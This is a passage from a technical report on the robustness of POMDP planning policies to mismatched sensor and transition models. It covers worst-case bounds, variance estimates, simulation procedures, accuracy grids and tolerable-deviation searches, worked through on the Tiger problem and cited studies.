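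Ross and colleagues tested their bounds on a 4 × 4 grid with one goal cell. The agent recognises the goal with certainty, but the other fifteen cells look alike. Reaching the goal earns 1 and sends the agent to a random cell. For transition noise of 0.2, they report a general bound of 24.96, a bound of 15.6 for absolute errors and a bound of 1.56 for fractional errors. The measured error was 1.12, and it grew in proportion to the noise.

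The close match between 1.56 and 1.12 is weaker evidence than it looks. All three bounds equal 7.8 times a distance. The bound of 24.96 therefore uses a distance of 3.2, but an L1 distance cannot exceed 2. The factor of 7.8 also implies a discount factor of about 0.61. Yet the expected reward in the undisturbed grid is 3.73, and because each step earns at most one point, the discount factor must be above 0.73. Even at 0.73, the smallest of the three bounds would be 4.1 (own calculation).

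Noise in the observations hardly mattered in the grid: raising it from 0 to 0.1 changed the expected reward only from 3.73 to 3.83, whereas the same amount of noise in the rewards lowered it to 3.36. But the sensor cannot tell fifteen of the sixteen cells apart, so its readings give a policy little information for noise to corrupt. Ross and colleagues also do not state whether they recomputed the policy for each noisy model. If they did, the figures show how the best value changes with the sensor, not how much reward a policy loses when its sensor model is wrong.

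### Errors from a limited sample

A worst-case bound treats every error as if an opponent had chosen it. When designers estimate a model by counting, the errors are random, and large ones are rare. Milani Fard, Pineau and Sun (2008), in *A Variance Analysis for POMDP Policy Evaluation*, use this to estimate how far the computed value of a fixed policy is likely to be from its true value. They write the policy as a finite-state controller and collect the equations for all pairs of node and state into one matrix equation,

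V = R + γTOΠV, with the solution V = (I − γTOΠ)⁻¹R.

T and O hold the transition and observation probabilities, Π records which node follows each observation, and I is the identity matrix. Counting gives T and O with errors T̃ and Õ. To a first approximation, the error in the value is

γ (I − γTOΠ)⁻¹ (T̃O + TÕ) ΠV.

This formula has the same components as the worst-case proof. ΠV holds the values after each observation, the middle bracket holds the errors in the probabilities, and the inverse matrix adds up their effects over the run. Unlike the proof, the formula uses the policy's own values and lets errors of opposite sign cancel. The counting errors average zero, so this expression does too. A systematic bias appears only in the second-order terms, and Milani Fard and colleagues report that it is usually much smaller than the random spread.

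When the Tiger sensor's accuracy is 0.85, the value of opening at a lead of two changes by about 3.1 for each percentage point of accuracy. An accuracy estimate from 1,000 labelled reports has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so the forecast value has a standard deviation of about 3.5 and a bias of about −0.1. The worst-case bound for a 1.1-point error is about 1,700.

Milani Fard and colleagues tested the method on a robot that asks a person which of two rooms to go to. The robot mishears with probability 0.15, and the person changes their mind with probability 0.05. The reward is −1 for asking, +10 for going to the right room and −40 for going to the wrong one. The team drew samples of 1,000 to 5,000 transitions, repeating each size 1,000 times. The computed value fell within one estimated standard deviation of the true value about 68% of the time, and within two about 95%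 of the time, as expected if the errors are normally distributed. They also compared policies that go to a room once it leads by one, two or three answers. With enough data, the policy that required a lead of two was clearly best, but the other two were still too close to rank.

The method assumes that the rewards are known and that the training data include the hidden states. Sometimes a better instrument can supply those states. In data from a depression trial with more than 4,000 patients, Milani Fard and colleagues treated the clinician's score as the true state and the patient's report by telephone as the noisy observation. The calculation covers only sampling error, so the estimated spread will be too small if the sensor drifts after the data collection or its reports are correlated.

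### Comparing sensors without measuring the error

Sometimes a designer knows only that the real sensor is worse than the assumed one. Blackwell dominance makes "worse" precise. One sensor Blackwell-dominates another if randomly altering its reports, without looking at the state, can reproduce the other's reports. For instance, randomly flipping one report in seven turns a Tiger sensor with 0.85 accuracy into one with 0.75 accuracy. The best achievable value is at least as high with the dominant sensor as with the other, because the agent could alter the reports itself.

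A designer who plans for a sensor that the real one dominates therefore has a forecast that the agent can always meet. In Tiger, an agent that planned for a sensor accuracy of 0.75, but has a sensor with accuracy 0.85, gets exactly its forecast of −0.5 if it flips one in seven reports at random. In this case the agent does better if it leaves the reports unchanged, which gives 16.3.

A policy can fail even when the true sensor dominates the assumed one. A sensor that is right only 10% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, since an agent that knows this can reverse every report and get 33.1. It therefore dominates an assumed sensor with accuracy 0.85. But an agent that assumes 0.85 does not reverse the reports, so it opens the tiger's door in nearly every game and gets −557.

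Blackwell dominance does not rank every pair of sensors. For example, suppose one sensor is correct with probability 0.7 when the tiger is on the left and 0.85 when it is on the right, while another is correct with probability 0.8 on both sides. A report of "left" multiplies the odds for the left by 4.7 with the uneven sensor and by 4 with the even one. A report of "right" multiplies the odds for the right by 2.8 with the uneven sensor and by 4 with the even one. Randomly altering a sensor's reports cannot strengthen its best evidence for either side, so neither sensor's reports can be altered to match the other's. *Convex Stochastic Dominance in Bayesian Localization, Filtering and Controlled Sensing POMDPs* (2019) gives examples in which a weaker condition, convex dominance, ranks two sensors that Blackwell dominance cannot.

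An ordering gives only the direction in which the best value changes. For small changes, the amount follows from the slope of the current best policy's value, with that policy held fixed. In Tiger, reducing sensor accuracy from 0.85 to 0.84 lowers the best value by 3.2.

### When old belief errors fade

The bound of Ross and colleagues allows for an agent that never recovers from a wrong belief, but in many problems the agent does recover. Suppose two agents start with different beliefs, receive the same observations and update with the same correct model. If their beliefs approach each other over time, the belief update, or filter, is called stable.

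Demirci and colleagues use filter stability to bound the loss. Let eₜ be the expected distance between the agent's belief and the correct one at step t. With two states, this is simply the difference in the probability of one of them. They show that

eₜ₊₁ ≤ K eₜ + c,

where c is the error that a single update with the wrong model can add. If K is below 1, old errors shrink by at least that factor at every step, and the average error in the long run is at most c / (1 − K). An agent that updates with the true model has c = 0, so only a wrong starting belief can separate it from the correct one, and the effect dies out.

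One formula for K is (1 − m)(3 − 2v). Here m is the overlap between the next-state distributions from the two states that differ most, and v is the corresponding overlap between their observation distributions. If the next state does not depend on the current one, m is 1 and K is 0. While the agent listens in Tiger, the tiger stays where it is, so m is 0. At an accuracy of 0.75, v is 0.5 and K is 2. The discounted bound requires γK to be below 1, but γK is 1.9 in this case, so the bound does not apply to Tiger.

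A more informative sensor makes K larger because one strong report can magnify a small difference between two beliefs, as happened earlier when a contradictory report widened a gap from 0.07 to 0.16. Over many reports, an informative sensor also pulls mistaken beliefs towards the truth. K does not reflect this effect, so the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. For example, if the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 before each report, the error in the odds stays limited even though γK is 1.52. The condition holds only once the switching probability exceeds about 0.24.

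Where it does hold, one factor of 1 / (1 − γ) disappears. Scale the distances between states so that the largest is 1, and let Δ be 1.5 times the sum of the largest L1 distances between the two transition models and between the two observation models. Let M be the most that the reward for one action can change per unit of distance between states. For an agent with the correct starting belief, the result of Demirci and colleagues implies

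regret ≤ Δ / (1 − γ) × [γ(L + L̂) + (M + (1 + γK)L̂) / (1 − γK)],

with L = M / (1 − γK) and L̂ the same quantity for the planning model. The last term in the bracket is the price of updating beliefs with the wrong model. Besides the condition on γK, which both models must meet, the result assumes a bounded state space, rewards that vary smoothly with the state, and observations that depend on the state but not on the action.

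In a version of Tiger where the tiger moves to a random door before every report and a report follows every action, old evidence is worthless and K is 0. With M at 110 and Δ at 0.3, the bound is about 2,570, compared with 15,200 from the formula of Ross and colleagues. If γ rises to 0.99, the bounds are about 13,100 and 396,000. Even the smaller bounds exceed the largest possible losses, which are 2,200 and 11,000 respectively, so stability does not make the guarantee usable here. But the bound does grow in proportion to the length of the run rather than to its square. For the same reason, Demirci and colleagues can bound the average loss per step in a process that never ends, provided that K is below 1 in both models.

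### Which distance between sensors matters

All these bounds compare the probabilities of observations, so assumed readings that lie close to the real ones do not guarantee a small loss. Demirci and colleagues show this with a sensor that returns a number between 0 and 1 and is pure noise. The planning model divides this interval into a thousand stripes and assumes that readings fall only in odd stripes in one state and only in even stripes in the other. Moving each assumed reading by about a thousandth would reproduce the real distribution, and a coarse histogram would show no difference. Yet the assumed sensor reveals the state perfectly. In Tiger, an agent with this model would be certain after one reading and, because the real readings are noise, would open the tiger's door half the time.

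Wrong transition models can cause similar trouble when the states are continuous. *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control* (2018) lists cases in which the assumed transition probabilities converge to the true ones but the best value does not. Ross and colleagues' argument rules this out when the largest L1 distance between the assumed and true probabilities, over all states and actions, goes to zero, so that distance must not go to zero in these cases.

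Designers sometimes deliberately use a wrong observation model because a learned model of camera images is too slow to use during planning. *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees* relates the value planned with a simpler model to the value in the original one, using total variation, which is the L1 distance up to a constant factor. The resulting guarantee holds with a stated probability.

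Demirci and colleagues show that if a sensor has normally distributed noise and the assumed readings are off by a constant amount, the L1 distance is at most about 0.8 times that offset divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In Hoey and Poupart's Tiger problem, where the standard deviation is 0.965, an offset of 0.1 gives a distance of at most 0.083. If the microphones were ten times as precise, the same offset would allow a distance of up to 0.83 (own calculation). A designer who installs a more precise sensor therefore has to calibrate it more carefully to keep the same guarantee.

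## Measuring sensitivity by running a policy in mismatched models

A designer can estimate how much a particular policy would lose by running it in a model whose sensor differs from the assumed one and recording the reward it collects. The general bounds are too loose for this, since in Tiger they exceed the largest possible loss. Simulation works for any policy that a computer can run, but the result has sampling error and covers only the sensors that the designer tries. As before, Tiger figures without a named source are this report's own calculations.

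### The procedure

The designer first fixes the policy and everything the agent keeps from planning, so that the agent is the same in every test. For a policy stored as alpha vectors, this includes the assumed observation model, which the agent uses to update its belief. A finite-state controller needs only its graph.

The next step is to choose the true models. For a sensor like the one in Tiger, their accuracies could range from the lowest plausible value to slightly above the assumed one. Errors that a single accuracy value cannot describe, such as correlated reports, are also worth including. *AeroBelief* (2026), a study of simulated aerial search, includes a detector that sometimes reports a target regardless of what is in view, or never reports one.

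The designer then runs many rollouts in each true model. The simulator draws the hidden state and generates reports with the true probabilities. The agent sees only the reports, interprets them with its assumed probabilities and acts. Rollouts in Tiger can stop after 200 steps because, with a discount factor of 0.95, later rewards can change the total by at most 0.07.

For each true model, the designer should report the mean return, a 95% interval around it, the drop and the regret. The interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the returns and n is the number of rollouts. The drop is the planner's forecast minus the mean. The regret is the best value achievable in the true model minus the mean, but that best value is often unknown. The designer can instead plan again for the true model, run the new policy there and subtract the original policy's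 mean return from the new policy's. Apart from sampling error, this difference is a lower bound on the regret, because a better policy may exist.

Running the policy in its own planning model is also a useful check. If the mean return there differs from the planner's forecast by more than sampling error, either the code or the planner's value estimate is wrong, and the mismatched runs are not worth interpreting until the error is fixed.

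### Keeping the wrong belief update

A common mistake is to update the agent's belief in the simulator with the sensor's true accuracy instead of the accuracy the agent assumes. This is easy to do by accident because a program that takes one model as input will use it both to generate the sensor reports and to interpret them. The test then measures performance in the policy-transfer setting of Demirci and colleagues, where the only error is in the plan, not the belief.

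In Tiger, this mistake hides all of the regret. At a true accuracy of 0.70, the agent that assumes 0.85 gets −45.7, a regret of 38.0. If its belief update used the true accuracy, it would get −7.7, the best possible value, and the designer would wrongly conclude that the policy has no regret.

Printing a few beliefs exposes the mistake. After two agreeing reports, this agent's belief should be 0.970 in every test, whatever the true accuracy. In larger problems, the designer can compute the correct belief alongside the agent's and record the distance between them. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) does this for agents that see increasingly corrupted images. One agent represents its belief with a set of samples and replaces 5% of them at random. At low noise, the L1 distance between its belief and the correct one is slightly above 0.1, about what the random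 samples alone would cause. The paper concludes that the belief update probably does not cause this agent's poor results at those noise levels.

The same agent also shows why the drop should be reported with the mean. Its performance falls more slowly with noise than that of some competitors, but it starts out much worse than the best planners in the comparison. An agent that ignored its sensor would have no drop, however poorly it performed.

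### How many rollouts are enough

At a true accuracy of 0.70, the return of the lead-two policy in Tiger has a standard deviation of about 57. The mean of 100 rollouts therefore has a standard error of about 5.7 and a 95% interval of about ±11 points. That many rollouts are enough to show that the policy has lost most of its forecast value of 19.4, but not to choose between policies of similar quality.

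Suppose two policies differ by 5 points and both have this standard deviation. With n rollouts each, the standard error of the difference is 57 × √(2/n), so the gap equals two standard errors when n is about 1,000. Even then, sampling error would push the measured gap below two standard errors in half of all experiments. Detecting the gap four times out of five takes about 2,000 rollouts per policy.

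The interval narrows in proportion to 1 / √n, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. Kraske and colleagues give this slow convergence as their reason for avoiding simulation. A pilot run in the planning model can also underestimate the number of rollouts needed, because the standard deviation of the returns there is only 30. A worse sensor makes the agent meet the tiger more often, which spreads out the returns, so the test at 0.70 needs 3.6 times as many rollouts as the planning model for the same precision.

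The uncertainty in the results depends on the number of independent rollouts. *AeroBelief* reports 5,184 policy evaluations for its tests of wrong detector probabilities and absent targets, but these reuse 216 tasks, with 24 evaluations per task. The paper states that they are not new independent environments. If results vary mainly from task to task, the uncertainty is closer to that of 216 observations than 5,184.

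#### Common random numbers

A comparison of two policies becomes more precise if both face the same luck. With common random numbers, the designer runs the policies in pairs that share their random draws and analyses the difference within each pair. If the two returns have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

A positive correlation makes the comparison more precise than it would be with the same number of independent runs, for which ρ = 0. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, used 44 runs to compare simulated tax policies with and without a basic income. The estimated change in a measure of wealth inequality was −0.039. The paired analysis gave an interval from −0.052 to −0.027, while treating the runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

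Suppose two agents play Tiger with a true sensor accuracy of 0.70. One opens a door when the reports for one side lead by two, and the other waits for a lead of three. If both face the same tiger positions and hear the same reports in each game, their returns have a correlation of 0.60, which halves the variance of the difference between them. With 100 pairs of games, the standard error of the mean difference is 4.6, compared with 6.5 for independent runs.

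Starting both runs from the same random seed is not enough to achieve this. Suppose the first draw places the tiger and the next two produce agreeing reports. One agent now opens a door, so the fourth draw places the tiger for its next game. The other agent is still listening, so the fourth draw decides its third report. From then on, the two runs use the same draws for different events. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the same fault in epidemic models. Even a placebo vaccine changes the course of a simulated epidemic, because the program makes an extra draw for each recipient and shifts all later ones. Each run is still valid by itself, but the two are no longer correctly paired. They fix this by computing each draw from the seed and a label for the event. In Tiger, the label could be "game 3, report 2".

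Pairing is an old idea in planning. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) removes the random number generator from a POMDP simulator and supplies the numbers from outside, so that every candidate policy faces the same fixed scenarios. But pairing does not always reduce variance. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which studies paired runs in the training of language-model agents, gives a counterexample. As the formula shows, a negative correlation makes the comparison less precise.

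#### Rare catastrophic outcomes

The usual confidence interval can be badly wrong if most of the loss comes from rare events. In an undiscounted version of Tiger that ends after the first opening, an agent with an accuracy of 0.85 and a lead of three opens the tiger's door in 0.55% of runs and gets 5.2 on average. In a batch of 100 runs, it has a 58% chance of never opening the tiger's door. The mean is then about 5.8, and because the returns differ only in the number of listens, the interval is narrow, at roughly 5.4 to 6.2. This interval excludes the true value, and the designer could not tell that from the data.

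It is therefore better to report the number of catastrophes separately. If none occurs in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on their probability is about 3/n, or 3% for 100 runs. In this game, a 3% chance of meeting the tiger would lower the average by 3.3 points. *AeroBelief* likewise does not assume that a detector with no observed false alarms has a false-alarm probability of zero. Estimating a small probability to within about 10% takes about 100 occurrences, or about 18,000 runs here.

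### The grid of assumed and true accuracy

Testing one policy under several true accuracies shows how much that policy loses. To find out which accuracy to assume, the designer can plan a policy for each of several assumed accuracies and run each one under every true accuracy. The grid below gives the exact results for Tiger, with no sampling error.

| Assumed accuracy | Lead at which the agent opens | True 0.60 | True 0.70 | True 0.75 | True 0.80 | True 0.85 |
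|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8 | **−17.8** | −13.0 | −10.9 | −8.7 | −6.6 |
| 0.70 | 4 | −28.4 | **−7.7** | −1.0 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −47.8 | −12.7 | **−0.5** | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 0.80 | 3 | −47.8 | −12.7 | −0.5 | **9.0** | 16.3 |
| 0.85 | 2 | −108.6 | −45.7 | −20.0 | 1.7 | **19.4** |

The assumed accuracy is correct in the bold diagonal entries. These values rise from −17.8 to 19.4 because the sensor improves, and they show what good planning can achieve with each sensor.

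Within a column, the actual sensor stays the same and only the assumed sensor model changes, so an entry's regret is how far it falls below the best entry in that column. The diagonal entry, where the assumed model matches the actual sensor, should be the best or tied for best. If another entry is clearly higher, the planner did not find the best policy for the matched case, and the grid reflects planning errors as well as errors in the sensor model.

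Each row shows how one policy performs as its sensor changes. The drop in performance is the amount by which an entry is lower than the diagonal entry in its row. Performance varies much more across the bottom row than across the top one. An agent that assumes 0.85 does best if it is right and worst if the sensor is poor, while an agent that assumes 0.60 gets a mediocre result with every sensor.

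Row averages depend on which true accuracies the designer included. In this grid, the row for an assumed accuracy of 0.70 has the highest average. Without the column for a true accuracy of 0.60, the rows for 0.75 and 0.80 would have the highest averages. A row average is useful only if its weights reflect how likely each true accuracy is.

### The HARPS grid

*HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulated search task in which a drone has ten minutes to intercept a moving target in an area of one square kilometre. The drone can ask a simulated person questions, such as whether the target is north of the farm. The person answers correctly with some probability, and the drone's model of the person assumes a value for that probability. The true and assumed values were each set to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, and every one of the 25 combinations was run for 50 trials.

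The drone made captures more often as the person's true accuracy rose, but the assumed accuracy had no clearly significant effect. Burks and colleagues also found that the drone did slightly better on average when the person was more accurate than assumed, which they read as a slight advantage for a pessimistic view of the person. They also varied the true and assumed probabilities that the person answers at all. The drone did clearly better when the true probability was higher, and the assumed value had minimal effect.

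With 50 trials per cell, each result is a rough estimate. If the drone catches the target in 75% of runs, the 95% interval extends 12 percentage points to either side, and two cells must differ by about 17 points before the difference can be distinguished from chance (own calculation). In a separate test with 250 trials per condition, the drone caught the target 82% of the time with the person's help and 63% without it. That 19-point benefit is barely larger than the smallest difference that can be detected between two 50-trial cells.

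Averaging a row raises the number of trials to 250, but two row averages must still differ by about 8 points to be distinguishable from chance. The grid is therefore evidence against a large average effect of the assumed accuracy, but an effect of 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed. An average can also hide poor performance at an extreme combination, such as when a person is right 30% of the time but the drone believes they are right 95% of the time.

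The advantage of pessimism could also be explained by the person's true accuracy, which averages 0.84 in the ten cells where the person is better than assumed and 0.50 in the ten where the person is worse (own calculation). More accurate people would produce better results even if the drone's assumption made no difference. The Tiger grid has the same bias. Its cells above the diagonal average 34 points more than those below it, but their regret is only 15 points lower, so more than half of the apparent advantage comes from the better sensors. A fair test compares cells within a column, but with 50 trials per cell, those comparisons are weak.

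This task lacks most of the features that make Tiger sensitive, so there is reason to expect a small effect. The drone has its own camera, which is 98% accurate, so it does not depend on the answers alone. The target keeps moving, which makes old answers less relevant. Asking a question subtracts 1 point, while a capture adds 100, and flying to the wrong place wastes time but does not end the search.

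Burks and colleagues also conclude that the planner can cope with a poor helper, because the drone never did significantly worse with a person than without one. But in a cell of 50 trials, the capture rate would have to fall to about 48% before it differed significantly from the unaided drone's 63% (own calculation). The HARPS grid therefore shows little more than that errors about the person were not disastrous in this task.

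### More recent grids

The pattern is clearer in the larger samples of *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026), which used 2,500 episodes for each setting. The paper tested a planner that adds the expected gain in information to the reward, on a version of Tiger that ends when the agent opens a door. The true accuracy was 0.85 throughout, so the results form one column of a grid.

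| Assumed accuracy | Agent opens the safe door | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.4% | 5.11 |
| 0.80 | 99.6% | 5.46 |
| 0.85 | 99.6% | 5.32 |
| 0.90 | 96.7% | 3.66 |
| 0.95 | 97.2% | 4.30 |

Overrating the sensor did more harm than underrating it, as in the exact calculations for Tiger. The formula for a random walk between two doors gives a success rate of 99.5% and a mean reward of 5.2 at a lead of three, and 97.0% and 4.0 at a lead of two. The five settings therefore probably produced only two different policies. The gap of 0.64 between the last two rows is only 1.2 standard errors, so chance could easily explain why the result for 0.95 looks better than the one for 0.90 despite the larger error (own calculation).

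In their second experiment, a diagnosis task with a true test accuracy of 0.80, performance also changed in jumps, but at different assumed accuracies. The planner was right in about 97.5% of episodes when it assumed 0.75 or 0.80, and in about 89% when it assumed 0.65, 0.85 or 0.90, so a large underestimate did as much harm as an overestimate. The planner looked only three steps ahead, which may be too few for further testing to look worthwhile when the tests seem weak.

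Cooper and Velasquez's figures give little support to their suggestion that valuing information makes an agent more robust to a wrong model than maximising reward alone. In the diagnosis task, overrating the tests by 0.10 lowered their planner's success rate by 8.4 points, from 97.4% to 89.0%. The reward-only planner's rate fell by 1.1 points, from 89.0% to 87.9%. Their planner did better when the model was correct, but lost most of its lead when the model was wrong.

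The same kind of grid works for errors in the transition model. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) uses a gambler who must reach a target sum through a series of bets. The planner assumes a winning probability of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 and then plays at other probabilities. When it assumes at least 0.5, the ordinary planner makes a single large bet, which fails badly if the true odds are lower. But when the odds favour the gambler and time does not matter, small bets reach a target more reliably. The large bet may therefore be a fault of the planner as well as of the assumed odds. Checking the grid's diagonal, where the assumed and true probabilities match, can detect this kind of confusion.

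### The best of many settings

Reporting the best result from many settings overstates how well that setting performs. Suppose 25 policies all have the same true value and the designer measures each with a standard error of 5.7 points. The highest of the 25 means will on average be about 11 points above the true value. The policy with that mean ranked first by chance and will probably score lower when tested again.

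The same effect exaggerates differences within a grid. If all 25 cells of the HARPS grid had a true capture rate of 75%, then with 50 trials each, the expected observed rates would be about 87% for the best cell and 63% for the worst (own calculation), a gap of 24 points where no true difference exists. A test at the 5% level would also flag one or two of the 25 cells as significant on average.

The remedy is to choose the setting with one set of rollouts and report its value from a fresh set. This applies to every method with a tunable parameter, such as the temperature of a softened policy or the amount of noise during training. The fresh set is still needed with common random numbers, because a search over fixed scenarios can find a policy that happens to suit them. Regret estimates have the same problem. If the designer takes the highest of many noisy means as the best value in the true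 model, the regret of every other policy will tend to look too large.

### Solving for the value exactly

For a finite-state controller, the designer can often skip the rollouts. The pair of hidden state and current node contains everything that affects the future, and it moves as a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on where it is now. Kraske and colleagues call it the product Markov chain. If a(n) is the action at node n, the probability of moving from the pair (s, n) to the pair (s′, n′) is

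T(s, a(n), s′) × Σₒ O(s′, a(n), o),

where the sum runs over the observations that lead from n to n′. O is the true observation model, while the nodes and their links come from the planning model. This excludes the mistake with the belief update, because the chain contains no belief that the true accuracy could correct.

The values of the pairs then follow from the linear equations described earlier. The five-node controller for Tiger has ten pairs, and because left and right mirror each other, only five different values. At a true accuracy of 0.70, write V₀ for the value at a lead of zero, V₊ for a lead of one for the tiger's actual side, V₋ for a lead of one for the other side, and S and F for opening the safe door and the tiger's door. Then

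V₀ = −1 + 0.95 (0.7 V₊ + 0.3 V₋)

V₊ = −1 + 0.95 (0.7 S + 0.3 V₀)

V₋ = −1 + 0.95 (0.7 V₀ + 0.3 F)

S = 10 + 0.95 V₀

F = −100 + 0.95 V₀.

The solution is V₀ = −45.7, V₊ = −36.2, V₋ = −72.3, S = −33.4 and F = −143.4. To test another true accuracy, the designer changes 0.7 and 0.3 and solves again. A similar set of linear equations gives the average squared return, which is used to calculate the standard deviation of 57 used above. The chain also gives the probability of even a very rare catastrophe without anyone having to observe one.

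The number of equations is the number of states times the number of nodes, but the equations are simple and most of their coefficients are zero. Kraske and colleagues used a 47-node controller for a 16,385-state problem in which a robot inspects and samples rocks. They treated each observation as a separate step, which gave a chain of about 1.5 million states. A search that had to evaluate this chain repeatedly took 31 minutes on a desktop computer. The search took nearly six minutes for a version with 6,273 states and less than ten seconds for smaller versions.

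Rollouts are still necessary when the policy has no finite list of nodes or the world has no finite list of states. The HARPS drone has neither, because it replans during flight and moves through continuous space. An alpha-vector policy becomes a finite controller only if the agent's beliefs repeat, as they do in Tiger, or if the designer merges similar beliefs. If the true sensor can produce an observation that the planning model rules out, the designer has to decide what the controller does next before either method can evaluate it.

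## How much sensor error a given policy can tolerate

Given a policy and an acceptable drop in performance, Kraske and colleagues calculate the largest error in the observation probabilities that keeps the drop within that limit. This is useful because a designer often knows what loss is acceptable but not how far the real sensor is from the assumed one. Testing a policy in mismatched models requires the designer to choose the sensor error first and then measure the loss. Robust planners, such as the one in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024), take a set of possible models as given and search for a new policy.

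### The tolerable deviation

Let O be the assumed observation model and O′ a possible true one. For a number δ between 0 and 1, Kraske and colleagues consider every O′ that satisfies

|O′(s′, a, o) − O(s′, a, o)| ≤ δ

for all states, actions and observations. The probabilities in O′ must still sum to one. An observation that the planning model rules out must stay impossible, and one that it allows must keep at least a small minimum probability, which was 0 in some of their tests and 0.01 in others. The tolerable deviation is the largest δ for which the policy's drop stays within the acceptable limit in every one of these models.

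The guarantee therefore covers errors in several probabilities at once. In Tiger, with a δ of 0.05, it covers a sensor with an accuracy of 0.80 on both sides, and one with 0.80 on the left and 0.90 on the right.

### Errors that stay fixed and errors that change

How much sensor error a policy can tolerate can depend on whether the error may change during a run. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "stickiness" for this. For example, a dented blade makes a delivery drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, which is a sticky error. The effect of wind is non-sticky because it changes from moment to moment. Some cases fall in between, such as a city that tries out several positions for its drone monitors before settling on one.

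An agent that can see the state needs no memory, so its worst case is usually the same whether an imagined opponent fixes the probabilities at the start or can change them later. Bovy and colleagues show that this no longer holds when the agent relies on memory. In one of their examples, the agent can guarantee itself a reward of 66⅔ if the opponent's choice is fixed, but only 65½ if the opponent can change it.

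Kraske and colleagues show the reason with a small rover problem. The rover can drive through a sandy corridor or take a longer route. It can cross sand with large, smooth grains or small, angular ones, but gets stuck if the grains are large and angular or small and smooth. It measures grain size and then texture, each with an accuracy of 0.99, and drives through if the measurements indicate sand it can cross. The reward is 1 for crossing, 0.9 for taking the longer route, and 0 for getting stuck.

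Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover would get stuck in it. If the rover correctly reads "large", a false reading of "smooth" sends it into the sand. But if it has misread the size as "small", the correct reading of "angular" sends it there. With a non-sticky error, the texture sensor can be less accurate after "large" and more accurate after "small". With a sticky error, its accuracy must be the same in both cases, so the misreadings that trap the rover after "large" sometimes save it after "small".

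When δ is 0.1, the worst value is 0.8466 for non-sticky errors and 0.8521 for sticky ones. The gap is small because the rover misreads the size at most 11% of the time. If a 10% drop is acceptable, the policy can tolerate a deviation of up to 0.1006 for non-sticky errors and 0.1078 for sticky ones.

The tolerable deviation for non-sticky errors is never larger than that for sticky errors, because an error that can change may also stay the same. A designer who calculates only the non-sticky figure may reject an adequate sensor, but will not accept an inadequate one by wrongly assuming that its error is fixed.

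In Tiger, the two figures are equal. At every lead, a correct report leaves the five-node controller in a better position than a false one, so the opponent always chooses the lowest permitted accuracy, 0.85 − δ (own calculation).

### The search

Raising δ adds models to the set and removes none, so the worst value cannot rise. A policy that fails at one δ therefore fails at every larger one. This lets Kraske and colleagues find the limit by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains it.

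Suppose the Tiger policy may lose 25% of its value of 19.4, so its value must stay above 14.5. The search starts with a δ of 1 and halves it each time the policy fails. At 0.25, the worst accuracy is 0.60 and the value is −108.6. The policy still fails at 0.0156, with a value of 14.3, but passes at 0.0078, with a value of 16.9 (own calculation). The limit therefore lies between these two, and repeatedly halving that interval narrows it to 0.0149. Reaching the precision of 10⁻⁷ that Kraske and colleagues use takes 24 halvings.

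Each test requires computing the policy's worst value for the given δ. For non-sticky errors, the opponent could choose a different error after every history, and the number of histories grows without limit. Kraske and colleagues prove that the opponent needs to consider only the hidden state and the controller's current node. From a given node, the controller behaves the same way whichever history led there, so remembering the history gives the opponent no advantage.

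The program can then calculate the worst value by repeated updating. It starts with a provisional value for each state-node pair. For each pair, it shifts as much probability as δ permits towards the observations that lead to the worst nodes, then computes a new value. It repeats this until the values settle. Because the choice for one pair doesn't restrict the choice for another, the method takes only polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

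The program must treat state transitions and observations as separate steps. If it combined them, each combined probability would have its own permitted range, and the opponent could use these ranges to change the transitions as well as the sensor readings. Separating the steps doubles the number of entries but keeps the transition probabilities fixed.

For sticky errors, the same probabilities must apply at every node. Lowering a probability may reduce the value at one node and raise it at another, as in the rover example, so the program must search over all the uncertain probabilities together. Kraske and colleagues show that no polynomial-time method exists for this unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In the worst case, the program's running time grows exponentially with the number of uncertain probabilities.

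Both methods require the policy to be a finite-state controller. If the policy is stored in a recurrent neural network, a designer would first have to extract a controller from the network, because the value of the network's policy has to be estimated by simulation (*Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs*).

### Results on three standard problems

Kraske and colleagues calculated the tolerable deviation for Tiger, for a rock-sampling robot on a 5 × 5 grid with three rocks, and for the crying baby problem, in which a carer hears crying and must decide whether the baby is hungry. The figures below are for non-sticky errors. The acceptable drop is a percentage of the magnitude of the policy's value in the planning model.

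| Acceptable drop | Tiger | Rock sampling | Crying baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.1413 | 0.0268 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.7063 | 0.1405 |
| 45% | 0.0260 | 1 | 0.2622 |
| 65% | 0.0367 | 1 | 0.3848 |
| 85% | 0.0469 | 1 | 0.4980 |

The Tiger policy loses 5% of its value if the sensor's accuracy is just 0.3 percentage points lower than assumed. The last row matches the formula for Tiger, which gives a value of 2.9 for opening a door at a lead of two when the accuracy is 0.803, or 15% of 19.4 (own calculation).

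Only some of the loss in these drops is regret. At a deviation of 0.0149, the accuracy is 0.835 and opening at a lead of two is still the best policy, so none of the 25% drop is regret. At a deviation of 0.0469, waiting for a lead of three would be worth 9.5, so 6.6 of the 16.5 points lost are regret and better planning could not recover the other 9.9 (own calculation).

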